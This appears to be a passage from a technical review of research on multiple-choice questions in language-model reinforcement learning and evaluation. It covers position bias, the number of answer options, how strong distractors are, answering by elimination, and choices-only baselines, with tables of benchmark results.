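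The PA-GRPO method shows each four-option question in five orderings: four rotations, which put every option in every place once, and the reverse order. It compares each sample's reward with the average over all five. If the model always answers C and the correct text is under C in one of the five, the average letter-match reward is 0.2. Before division by the standard deviation, the C answers have an advantage of +0.8 in that ordering and −0.2 in the other four, so training discourages C where it is wrong.

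Under Dr. GRPO, the pooled average doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it makes the correction happen at every step. With separate groups, the correction happens only when a rare sample breaks the habit.

PA-GRPO also adds a consistency reward, which is +1 if the chosen text matches the most common choice across all the orderings and −1 otherwise, multiplied by a weight λ. The accuracy reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, a correct answer in the minority therefore gets 1 − λ, and a wrong answer in the majority gets −1 + λ. The correct answer gets the higher reward as long as λ is below 1, but a wrong answer still gets a bonus for matching the majority. Zheng and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and report less bias than rival methods on seven benchmarks, while maintaining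 accuracy. Three of those benchmarks consist of exam questions, which they tested in all 24 possible orderings.

### Training and testing with different numbers of options

Guo and colleagues studied how ordinary training changes the letters a model chooses. They rearranged the options in ten-option MMLU-Pro questions so that each letter from A to J was correct equally often. They then drew eight responses per question from Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before training, after training on two-option questions and after training on ten-option questions. Training on two-option questions made both models choose A and B too often. Training on ten-option questions gave a nearly even spread, and the untrained models fell in between.

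Only A and B ever earned a reward in the two-option run, which explains its result. The models must still have chosen other letters on the ten-option test, since they scored about 50% and a model that answered only A or B could score no more than 20%.

Accuracy also depended on whether the number of options in training matched the number in testing. Guo and colleagues kept each question's correct answer and removed randomly chosen distractors to make versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options. They trained models on 8,004 questions in each version and tested each model on 1,413 other questions in all five versions. For the "Mixed" rows, they randomly assigned each training question one of the five numbers of options. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

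| Model | Options in training | Test: 2 | Test: 4 | Test: 6 | Test: 8 | Test: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.27 | 67.82 | 60.50 | 54.28 | 52.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 79.95 | 69.96 | 63.79 | 57.40 | 56.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 79.57 | 69.58 | 64.07 | 59.21 | 57.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76.76 | 69.65 | 63.93 | 60.92 | 58.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 76.98 | 69.79 | 63.32 | 60.19 | 58.61 |
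| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed | 80.01 | 70.21 | 62.86 | 59.46 | 57.56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.61 | 64.19 | 56.34 | 49.50 | 46.66 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4 | 72.15 | 65.15 | 58.22 | 51.92 | 48.57 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6 | 71.17 | 64.36 | 57.49 | 52.71 | 49.68 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8 | 67.68 | 61.59 | 56.34 | 52.13 | 48.37 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.68 | 63.67 | 57.82 | 53.50 | 50.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | Mixed | 71.29 | 64.57 | 56.99 | 51.94 | 49.01 |

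Among the runs trained on a single number of options, Llama scored highest on every test when that number matched the test's. Qwen did so on three of the five tests. Each score has a sampling error of a little over one point, so many of the differences between neighbouring option counts could be noise, but the differences between two and ten options are too large for that. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 6.2 points lower and Qwen 3.4 points lower after training on two options instead of ten. On the two-option test, Llama scored 3.3 points lower and Qwen 8.9 points lower after training on ten options instead of two.

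Guo and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to the number of choices. They repeated the extreme cases with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and included the scores it had before training.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.88 | 62.63 |
| After two-option training | 86.13 | 62.92 |
| After ten-option training | 83.79 | 67.94 |

Two-option training raised the two-option score by 4.3 points and the ten-option score by 0.3, which is well within sampling error. Ten-option training raised the ten-option score by 5.3 points and the two-option score by 1.9. Some of what the model learned from ten options therefore carried over to two, but little carried over the other way. So a model trained on four-option MedQA and tested on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, may have learned more medicine than its score shows.

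One remedy is to add options. Guo and colleagues had each model write eight more wrong options for the two-option questions, then trained it on the expanded questions. Scores on the ten-option test rose from 52.4% to 56.1% for Llama and from 46.7% to 50.7% for Qwen. Qwen matched its score from training on the original ten options, while Llama fell 2.5 points short, possibly because of the quality of the new options.

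Mixing the sizes is simpler. After mixed training, Llama averaged 66.0% over the five tests, level with its best single-size result, and Qwen averaged 58.8%, 0.4 points below its best. On ten-option questions, however, both models scored about a point lower than after ten-option training. Mixing is mainly useful to developers who don't know which format the model will be given.

### Strong models and shuffled options

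If models learned to favour certain answer positions on a large scale, shuffling an exam's options should change their scores. Ku (2026) tested this in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* by giving eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the Law School Admission Test, with the options in both original and shuffled order. None of the eight showed a significant change. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one, while Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%.

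A non-significant difference may only mean that the test was too small to detect one, so Ku also ran equivalence tests. These check whether the data can rule out a change larger than a set margin, here two percentage points. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for the whole exam and for each of its two sections. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B passed two of the three tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking passed one. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, passed none, although their total scores changed little (56.7% to 57.5%, and 63.2% to 63.1%).

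Shuffling the options changed whether the answer was correct on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the six stronger models, and on 25% to 30% for the two small ones. Ku attributes the small models' changes to randomness, since gains and losses were nearly equal. This is plausible, because when asked the same question five times, these models gave the same answer every time on less than half of the questions.

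However, equal gains and losses don't rule out position bias. A model that always answered C on a five-option exam with a balanced key would score 20% before shuffling and about 20% after, gaining about as many questions as it lost. The letters a model chooses are better evidence, and Ku found no significant departure from an even spread for any model. A model that scores 97% or 98% also gives too few wrong answers for a bias to matter much.

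*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. They compared shuffled and unshuffled options for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B on six clinical datasets, using the original distractors and two sets of new ones. The average score across the six datasets changed by 0.14 to 0.82 points. Scores on single datasets changed more, by up to about three points for Qwen on questions from *The Lancet*, but they also varied by about a point between runs.

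A more sensitive test puts the correct answer in the same position for every question and repeats the exam for each position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to MMLU in English and its translations. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer. None of these models used an extended thinking mode, and "steps" means that the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

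| Model | English, direct answer | English, steps | Chinese, steps | Arabic, steps | Spanish, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Written reasoning shrinks the gap in English for most models, and larger models usually have smaller gaps. However, GPT-5.2 still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune" to position bias, based on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to remove.

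Results for thinking models are less favourable on questions with several correct options. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, tested 27 models on such questions and found that some avoided certain letters even when those letters were correct. Their measure of how much a model's success at finding correct options varies by letter was 18.8 for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and 6.6 without it. The questions had 3 to 16 options, so later letters appeared less often and their figures are noisier.

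Position bias can also enter training through a reward model, a network trained to score answers as people would. A letter-match reward can strengthen a position habit only through the answer key, whereas a reward model can itself score answers in some positions higher. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found position bias in all five reward models they tested. They moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured how much each model's accuracy varied. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation across the four positions was 7.6 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, the leading model on a public ranking, and 27.7 points for an older model based on DeBERTa. On MMLU it was only 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B. The older model favoured the last option, and the other four favoured the first over the last. Fein and colleagues reduced the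 older model's standard deviation on the mathematics questions to 4.3 points by removing the directions in its internal activations that encode position.

No published study appears to have measured how much accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer before and after ordinary letter-match training. Guo and colleagues came closest, but they report only which letters the models chose, and they cover only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Results for strong models cannot isolate the effect of letter-match training, because their developers trained them on many kinds of task. A direct test would apply Li and colleagues' procedure to one model before training and again after separate training runs with a skewed answer key, a balanced key and freshly shuffled options.

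## Eliminating weak options

A model that favours no letter can still beat chance through elimination, which means rejecting some options and choosing among the rest. A blind guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If the model discards two wrong options and guesses between the other two, it is right 50% of the time. In general, discarding m wrong options out of n raises the success rate from 1/n to 1/(n − m).

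With eight samples, Schumann and Riezler's solvability weight averages about 0.88 for a model that has narrowed four options to two, so a lucky guess between those two keeps most of its advantage.

### Knowledge and appearance

A doctor reading the question about the pregnant patient would rule out doxycycline and ciprofloxacin because they may harm the fetus. This kind of elimination takes medical knowledge, and doctors also use it to diagnose patients. A model can also reject an option because it is shorter, vaguer or phrased differently from the others, which takes no medical knowledge. The letter-match reward is the same in both cases.

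In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) sort reasoning traces by strategy and distinguish elimination by knowledge from the use of shallow cues. They count a trace as elimination by knowledge when the model rejected an option because spiders eat insects, not grass. They count another as using a shallow cue because the model chose 1.5 for being the "messiest" number among the options.

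Eliminating wrong options by knowledge is a slightly different skill from finding the right answer. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same questions twice, once for the correct options and once for the incorrect ones. On the Chinese part of MedQA, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 77.1% when asked for the correct options and 74.4% when asked for the incorrect ones. On MMLU, GLM-4-9B did better when asked for the incorrect options (68.7% against 66.5%), so neither wording is always easier. Of the Chinese medical questions that Qwen got right under at least one wording, it got only 78% right under both.

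*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) scores 31 models on elimination. A model lists the options it identifies as wrong and earns the share of distractors it lists, or nothing if it also lists the correct answer. Switching from ordinary accuracy to this score changed the models' ranking more than rewording the ordinary instructions did. Llama 3.1 models, for example, tended to eliminate few options.

The clearest measurements of eliminating options by their appearance come from models that read images. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, showed models a photograph and four descriptions, and varied the length of the descriptions. GPT-4o chose the correct description of a bird 62.8% of the time when all four were short. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% when only the three wrong descriptions were long, although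 the correct one was about as informative as before, and rose to 92.8% when only the correct one was long. Blurring the photographs strengthened the preference for long options, which suggests that models rely on the options' appearance most when they have little other evidence. Telling the models to find and discard the wrong options did not solve the problem, and neither did three other remedies.

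Developers who write questions for reinforcement learning try to remove cues that give away the answer in advance. *OmniReasoner* (2026), a system that answers questions about video, instructs the question-writing model to keep all four options within 10–15% of each other in length and never to make the correct one the longest or shortest. It then has a second model try to answer without seeing the video, and discards the questions that model can answer with high confidence.

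### How tempting a distractor is

Guo and colleagues measure elimination from the other side, by asking how often each wrong option attracts the model. They define the strength of distractor j as

strengthⱼ = (samples that choose distractor j) / (samples that choose any wrong option)

and set it to 0 if no sample is wrong. In the invented example for the pregnant patient, the eight samples ended in A, E, C, A, E, B, A and D, and E was correct. Six samples were wrong and three of them chose ampicillin (A), so its strength is 0.5. Options B, C and D each have a strength of about 0.17, and F has a strength of 0.

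A distractor's strength is relative to the other distractors for the same question, so it doesn't measure how hard the question is. If a model answers correctly seven times out of eight, the one distractor it chose still has a strength of 1.

To test whether distractor strength matters in training, Guo's team reduced ten-option MMLU-Pro questions to the correct answer and one distractor. They chose the distractor at random, or used eight trial answers from a model to pick the strongest or the weakest. Eight answers leave at least one of the nine distractors unchosen, so the weakest always had a strength of 0. The table gives the trained models' accuracy, in per cent, on the same ten-option test as in the experiments on the number of options.

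| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Strongest for the other of the two models | 52.25 | 46.94 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |

Training with the weakest distractor lowered Qwen's score by 6.8 points compared with a random one, far more than sampling error. Llama's drop of 3.1 points is probably real too. Choosing the strongest distractor raised scores by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, well within sampling error. Guo's team also conclude that distractors work best when the model being trained has selected them itself, but for Qwen it made almost no difference which model selected them. The experiment mainly shows that useless distractors do harm. Even with the strongest distractors, models trained on two options scored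 5.4 and 3.1 points lower than the same models trained on all ten, partly because the test also had ten options.

Weak distractors seem to do harm by making questions too easy. During training, Guo's team tracked the share of questions that the model answered correctly in all of its samples. This share rose quickly when the distractor was weak, so the model was soon learning nothing from much of its data. Its answers also became shorter, probably because it could reject an absurd option without working through the problem. With strong distractors or all ten options, the share was lower and the answers stayed longer.

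### Replacing distractors round by round

Guo and colleagues built a method on this measure, Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which rewrites the distractors of a question and leaves the question and the correct answer alone. It uses a writer, by default Qwen2.5-32B, and an evaluator, which is the model they intend to train. The evaluator answers each version of the question several times, giving only a letter. The procedure runs for seven rounds:

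1. **Measure.** The evaluator answers the original question. Distractors with a strength above 0 stay, and the others lose their places.
2. **Fill.** While places are empty, the writer proposes enough new distractors to fill them. The evaluator answers again, and each new distractor that attracts at least one answer stays.
3. **Replace.** Once every place has a working distractor, the writer proposes one candidate per round in place of the weakest. The candidate stays only if its strength is higher.
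4. **Select.** From all the versions tried, the procedure picks the one with the most working distractors. If several tie, it picks the one that the evaluator answers correctly least often. Original distractors fill any places that are still empty.

Throughout, a separate check compares each new distractor with the correct answer and rejects it if the two mean the same.

One example describes a 58-year-old man who returns five days after a heart attack with dizziness and low blood pressure. A catheter finds unexpectedly high oxygen in the artery leading to the lungs, and the test-taker must say what the doctor would hear through a stethoscope. The oxygen reading points to a hole in the wall between the lower chambers of the heart, through which oxygen-rich blood leaks to the right side. The answer is a harsh, loud murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone that lasts throughout each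 heart contraction.

The evaluator answered the original version correctly every time, so every distractor had a strength of 0. In the first productive filling round, the writer proposed three other murmurs, and the evaluator wrongly chose two of them. A later round filled the third place with a low rumbling murmur. Then a click with a late murmur replaced one of the first two distractors, and a soft, blowing murmur at the tip of the heart replaced the other.

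That last distractor is a good one because it is typical of a leaking mitral valve, another complication that can appear within days of a heart attack. The oxygen reading is the best clue for telling the two apart, so a model that recognises only "heart attack, then new murmur" can now choose wrongly. The writer did not need to understand this distinction. In explaining one of its proposals, it wrongly attributed the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve. The printed example is also flawed because it lists the same four options for the original question and the final one. It shows how the replacements proceed but not what the weak distractors looked like.

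### When a new distractor is also correct

Searching for the options a model is most likely to choose can turn up a second correct answer, because the model is likely to choose that too. Guo's team checked 35,000 generation rounds on 5,000 MedQA questions and found 652 candidates that matched the correct answer, on 222 questions (4.44%). Most were alternative medical names, such as temporal arteritis for giant cell arteritis. If such an option stayed in the question, a model that chose it for sound reasons would receive a reward of 0.

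The true figure is probably higher. Under the check's instructions, an option fails only if it means exactly the same as the keyed answer, so any difference in specificity, certainty or scope lets it through. A distractor that is correct but slightly broader than the keyed answer would therefore pass, and it would then be kept because the evaluator often picks it. IDC also has no expert review like the one that caught such distractors in MMLU-Pro.

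Despite this drawback, IDC reduced the rate of spurious rewards from 0.260 to 0.110 in 200 annotated pairs of responses to MedQA questions. Blind guessing among four options would give a rate of only 0.25 even if every trace were flawed. Many of the traces were surely sound, so the flawed ones must have reached the correct letter more often than blind guessing would, as expected if the model was eliminating options. Part of the drop may reflect harder questions, which produce fewer correct answers of every kind.

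### Gains over ordinary training

To test whether curated questions make better training data, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA with either the original distractors ("ordinary RL" in the table) or curated ones. They then tested the models on MedQA and four other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: ordinary RL | Qwen: IDC | Llama: untrained | Llama: ordinary RL | Llama: IDC |
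|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 47.21 | 49.25 | 49.80 | 59.07 | 62.14 | 66.14 |
| SuperGPQA (clinical) | 25.62 | 25.53 | 27.91 | 33.25 | 33.58 | 35.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 44.38 | 46.21 | 49.51 | 58.56 | 57.46 | 60.76 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.24 | 10.98 | 11.88 | 14.29 | 16.29 | 19.31 |
| PubMedQA | 69.50 | 72.50 | 74.00 | 78.00 | 77.80 | 77.60 |
| Average | 39.39 | 40.89 | 42.62 | 48.63 | 49.45 | 51.90 |

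The paper's headline gains of 3.23 points for Qwen and 3.27 for Llama are measured against the untrained models. IDC's gains over ordinary RL, which isolate the effect of the distractors, were 1.73 and 2.45 points. Ordinary RL itself gained 1.50 and 0.82 points, so curation roughly doubled the benefit of training for Qwen and quadrupled it for Llama. Rewriting the distractors takes about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training run.

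Guo's team repeated the experiment with three random seeds, but this does not settle the size of the gain, because the rows labelled as ordinary RL appear to contain the untrained models' scores. The averages in those rows, 39.33 and 48.59, are almost exactly the untrained models' averages, and the scores match within about 0.1 points on every test set. The IDC result is stable across the repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points in the average for both models.

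Better evidence comes from runs that varied who wrote the distractors. The team trained Qwen2-7B, Llama and the larger Qwen2.5-14B five times each, using distractors from a different writer each time. One of the five writers was the model itself. All 15 runs beat ordinary RL on average accuracy, by 0.6 to 1.7 points for Qwen2-7B, 2.4 to 3.0 for Llama and 0.8 to 1.4 for the 14B model. The main table has only one ordinary run per model, and an unlucky one would inflate all five of that model's gains. But this would have to happen for all three models, so the gain is probably real and about one to three points.

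Measuring the strength of distractors seems to matter as well as rewriting them. When a model rewrote all of a question's distractors in one pass, without testing which ones worked, the trained model did worse than with IDC.

In law, Guo's team used Qwen2.5-14B and about 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Averaged over three runs, the untrained model scored 61.72%, ordinary RL 68.32% and IDC 71.05%. Here the untrained model and ordinary RL have different scores, so the comparison is sound. But the test set was a tenth of the questions, or about 100, so IDC's 2.73-point gain over ordinary RL is about three more correct answers.

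### Harder questions and better questions

Rewriting distractors to make them harder can make some questions easier. Yang and colleagues rewrote the distractors in six clinical datasets using a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, drugs, symptoms and other medical concepts. Their program starts from concepts in the question and follows links to related concepts, avoiding the answer. A language model then turns each path into a wrong option. The new options lowered DeepSeek V3's average accuracy from 67.0% to 56.9%, compared with 59.0% when the language model wrote distractors without the graph. But MedXpertQA, the set for specialists, became easier. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 21.7% to 30.1% with the graph and to 37.6% without it, and the other five models also improved. On very difficult questions, the language model's distractors were evidently weaker than the originals.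 IDC partly guards against this because it keeps original distractors that already mislead the evaluator, although it may later replace them.

*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) also compares distractors written by several models and finds them similar to one another but mostly unlike those that people wrote. This may be why the choice of writer made so little difference to IDC. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) brought model-written distractors closer to human ones by showing the model worked examples and asking it to justify each distractor. Human-like distractors are a sensible goal for an exam, but training needs options that mislead the model being trained, and these may not be the ones that mislead students.

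*CasePlay* (2026) separates difficulty from quality in training. In this medical system, one model writes multiple-choice questions from published case reports and another learns to answer them. Its developers took questions, written by an earlier method, that the answering model got right exactly half the time, which is the ideal difficulty by the usual standard. They trained on a random selection of these in one run, and in another on those that scored well for combining clues, depth of reasoning and plausible options. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 63.1% to 63.5% with the random selection and to 64.3% with the higher-scoring questions. Answers became a fifth shorter in the random run and 30% longer in the other. Guo's team found a similar difference between weak and strong distractors. Since the score combines three qualities, the result does not show how much the options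 contributed.

The same system updates its question writer as the answering model improves. Freezing the writer lowered the final average from 66.2% to 63.2%. IDC tests its distractors against the untrained model and then fixes them for the whole run. A distractor that was tempting at the start may become easy to reject halfway through and stop contributing to training. Repeating the curation during training would be an obvious extension and would need only modest extra compute.

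### Medical knowledge or better comparison

A model trained on curated distractors might learn that a hole between the heart's chambers raises the oxygen reading and that a leaking valve usually doesn't. It might instead learn a more general habit, such as checking every option against every finding before it answers. Either would raise its exam scores, but the habit would be less useful when a patient's complaint comes without a list of options.

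It is hard to tell from the experiments of Guo's team which of these happened, because four of their five test sets are lettered exams. In the fifth, PubMedQA, the model answers questions about medical research with "yes", "no" or "maybe". There, IDC beat ordinary RL by 1.5 points for Qwen but fell 0.2 points short for Llama, which had gained four points on MedQA itself. Guo's team attribute this to Llama's greater sensitivity to question format. If they are right, part of what Llama learned from the curated questions was specific to choosing among lettered options.

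Options can also draw a model away from working out the answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what characters in a story believe about each other. Reasoning models given a list of options often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for reasons to support one option or another. Removing the options substantially improved their results, but a version of Qwen3-8B that answered without extended reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Stronger distractors might draw reasoning models away from deduction even more, since each is written to offer a plausible justification.

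*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that skills learned on multiple-choice questions can carry over to tasks without options. GPT-5 hid several steps of a worked solution and wrote wrong alternatives, and the model in training had to pick the missing steps. With three options, the model tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the steps, and most problems became too easy. With nine options, it got over 70% of the problems right on some attempts and wrong on others. Elimination is harder with more options because the model must check each one within a limited answer length.

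Lu and colleagues then resumed training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving. With the new questions, it gained 2.7 points on mathematics and 2.1 on programming, compared with 0.6 and 1.0 from further training on the old data. These tests require the model to produce its own answer or program, so it had learned more than how to compare options. However, the experiment compared new questions with old ones, not strong distractors with weak ones. Choosing a missing step in a derivation may also teach more reasoning than choosing a drug from a list.

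Medical exam scores can also rise without new medical knowledge. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four models on general puzzles, none specifically medical, about finding the best explanation. Besides correct answers, they rewarded traces that accounted for the evidence and reasoned from it towards an explanation. All four models improved on MedQA, and did better than the same models trained with a reward for correct answers alone. The one model whose traces they examined in detail also eliminated rival explanations more often, although no reward targeted this. The models already had the medical facts, and training made them better at using those facts to reject the alternatives.

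## Answering from the options without the question

A model can use its knowledge to eliminate options by comparing them with the question, but many models also beat chance when they see only the options. The question about the pregnant patient has six options: ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin and "none of the above". Doctors use nitrofurantoin almost only for bladder infections, and they avoid two of the other drugs in pregnancy. Someone who saw only this list could guess that the question is about a pregnant woman with a bladder infection, and choose correctly. In a choices-only test, researchers delete the question, show the model the options and compare its accuracy with chance.

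### From missing premises to missing questions

The method comes from research on natural language inference, in which a program decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that never saw the premises. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always gave the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried. Crowd workers had written SNLI's hypotheses to fit a given label, and some of the words they used occur mostly under one label.

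*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on multiple-choice tests of common sense without showing it the questions. It counted the answer to which Gopher gave the highest probability as the model's choice. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right ending of a short story from four, this choice was correct 57.0% of the time, compared with 79.1% when Gopher also saw the story. A related model with 44 million parameters scored only 25.8% without the story, so the larger model got more from the endings alone. But on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, Gopher scored 50.8% without the question, close to the 50% expected from chance.

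In *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), four open models read a few solved examples and then answered from the options alone. They beat the baseline of always giving the most common letter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. To check whether the models had memorised the exams, the team replaced all four options with the correct answer, or left them blank, so that only memory could supply the letter. Accuracy beat the baseline only once, and barely. The models also did better on two of the three benchmarks when they saw all four options together than when they judged each one separately, so they were comparing options. In another test, Llama 2 had to guess the missing question before answering. Of the 43 usable guesses that led to the right answer, 42% matched the original question.

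A choices-only score above chance shows that the options contain information about the answer and that the model can extract it. It doesn't show that the model depends on that information when it also has the question. A score at chance doesn't prove that the dataset is sound either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes SNLI examples that a model gets wrong from the hypothesis alone but right when it also sees one noun from the premise. For example, when the hypothesis is about a crying child and the noun is "camera", the label is contradiction, apparently because children facing a camera are usually smiling. Similarly, a model might be able to answer an exam question from only the options and the word "pregnant".

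### Twelve reasoning models without the question

The models in the 2024 tests answered immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger asked whether written reasoning makes models better at answering from the options alone. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning first.

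All 12 models scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question present, it helped in 25 or 27 of the 36 (the paper gives both figures). The table shows choices-only accuracy, in per cent, for six of the models.

| Model | ARC, direct answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
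|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its traces much longer but its choices-only accuracy only slightly higher. Adding "I don't know" as an extra option changed these six models' scores by less than five points.

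On ARC and MMLU, every model's accuracy was much higher with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well without the question when they answered directly. Reasoning widened the gap between accuracy with and without the question, which suggests that it helps models use the question more than it helps them use cues in the options.

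### How the models did it

Balepur's team read 180 choices-only traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and sorted them by strategy. A second reader labelled 20 of them independently and agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies:

- **Recalling facts.** The model picks an option because it is true on its own.
- **Elimination.** It rejects options that are false on their own.
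- **Finding patterns.** It looks for a property that groups the options or sets one apart.
- **Inferring the question.** It guesses what the question was and answers that.
- **Shallow cues.** It relies on something that takes no relevant skill, such as how a number looks.

One model, given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. On ARC, the questions that models inferred matched the originals in meaning 83% of the time when the models answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

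Many correct answers came with a correct reconstruction of the question, but these rates don't establish how the models arrived at it. Balepur's team could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in pretraining, although no inferred question had exactly the original wording.

In a regression on the ARC traces, using a shallow cue roughly halved the odds of a correct answer (p = 0.002). Balepur's team also list traces that contradict their own answers as a significant predictor of failure, but their table gives p = 0.067, above their threshold of 0.05. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

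The sorting is only useful if the traces reflect how the models chose. Balepur's team ran three checks:

1. Models usually gave the same answer with reasoning as without it, far more often than chance would produce.
2. GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. It could not tell whether the pick was correct.
3. They altered the options of 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the correct option or making it false. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

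A trace could pass the first two checks even if the model wrote it to justify an answer it had already chosen. The third check is stronger, but it covers only conspicuous changes, and a trace may mention a duplicated option but omit a subtler cue. Balepur's team therefore treats the traces as "soft evidence".

They did confirm one cue by changing an option. The question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Seeing only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle all belonged in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

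### Separating shortcuts from good guesses

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tests for this distinction automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and guess the original question. The tool reports a shortcut only if they choose correctly but their guess does not match the real question. GPT-5 judges whether the two questions match, and it agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases.

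The stricter definition makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The models chose correctly without the question 83% of the time, but the tool found shortcuts in only 6% of the questions. The same toolkit also found 47% of the questions online, so the models may have remembered some of the correct answers from the test, which is no better than using a shortcut.

Lucky guesses can also produce false reports of shortcuts. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be correct about 16% of the time. The tool reported shortcuts in 12% of MMLU questions, so some of those reports may be false.

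If models relied on these shortcuts in ordinary exams, they should score higher on the flagged questions. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models shown the full questions averaged 73% on the flagged ones and 77% on the others. SuperGPQA was an exception, with 53% on flagged questions and 47% on the rest. The audit included no specialised medical benchmarks.

### Medical and legal exams

Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *PersianMedQA*, ran a choices-only test on questions from Iranian medical residency exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6% from the four options alone, compared with 25% for guessing and 82.4% when it also saw the question. It scored highest on medical ethics, at 46.8%, where the team found three kinds of cue. Some options named accepted principles, such as informed consent. Others, such as "withhold information from patient", broke a basic rule, so the model could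 discard them. Correct options also tended to use formal ethical vocabulary.

The 46.8% includes answers that use knowledge the exam is supposed to test, such as rejecting an option because doctors should not withhold information, and answers that don't, such as preferring an option because it sounds like a textbook. The test cannot separate the two.

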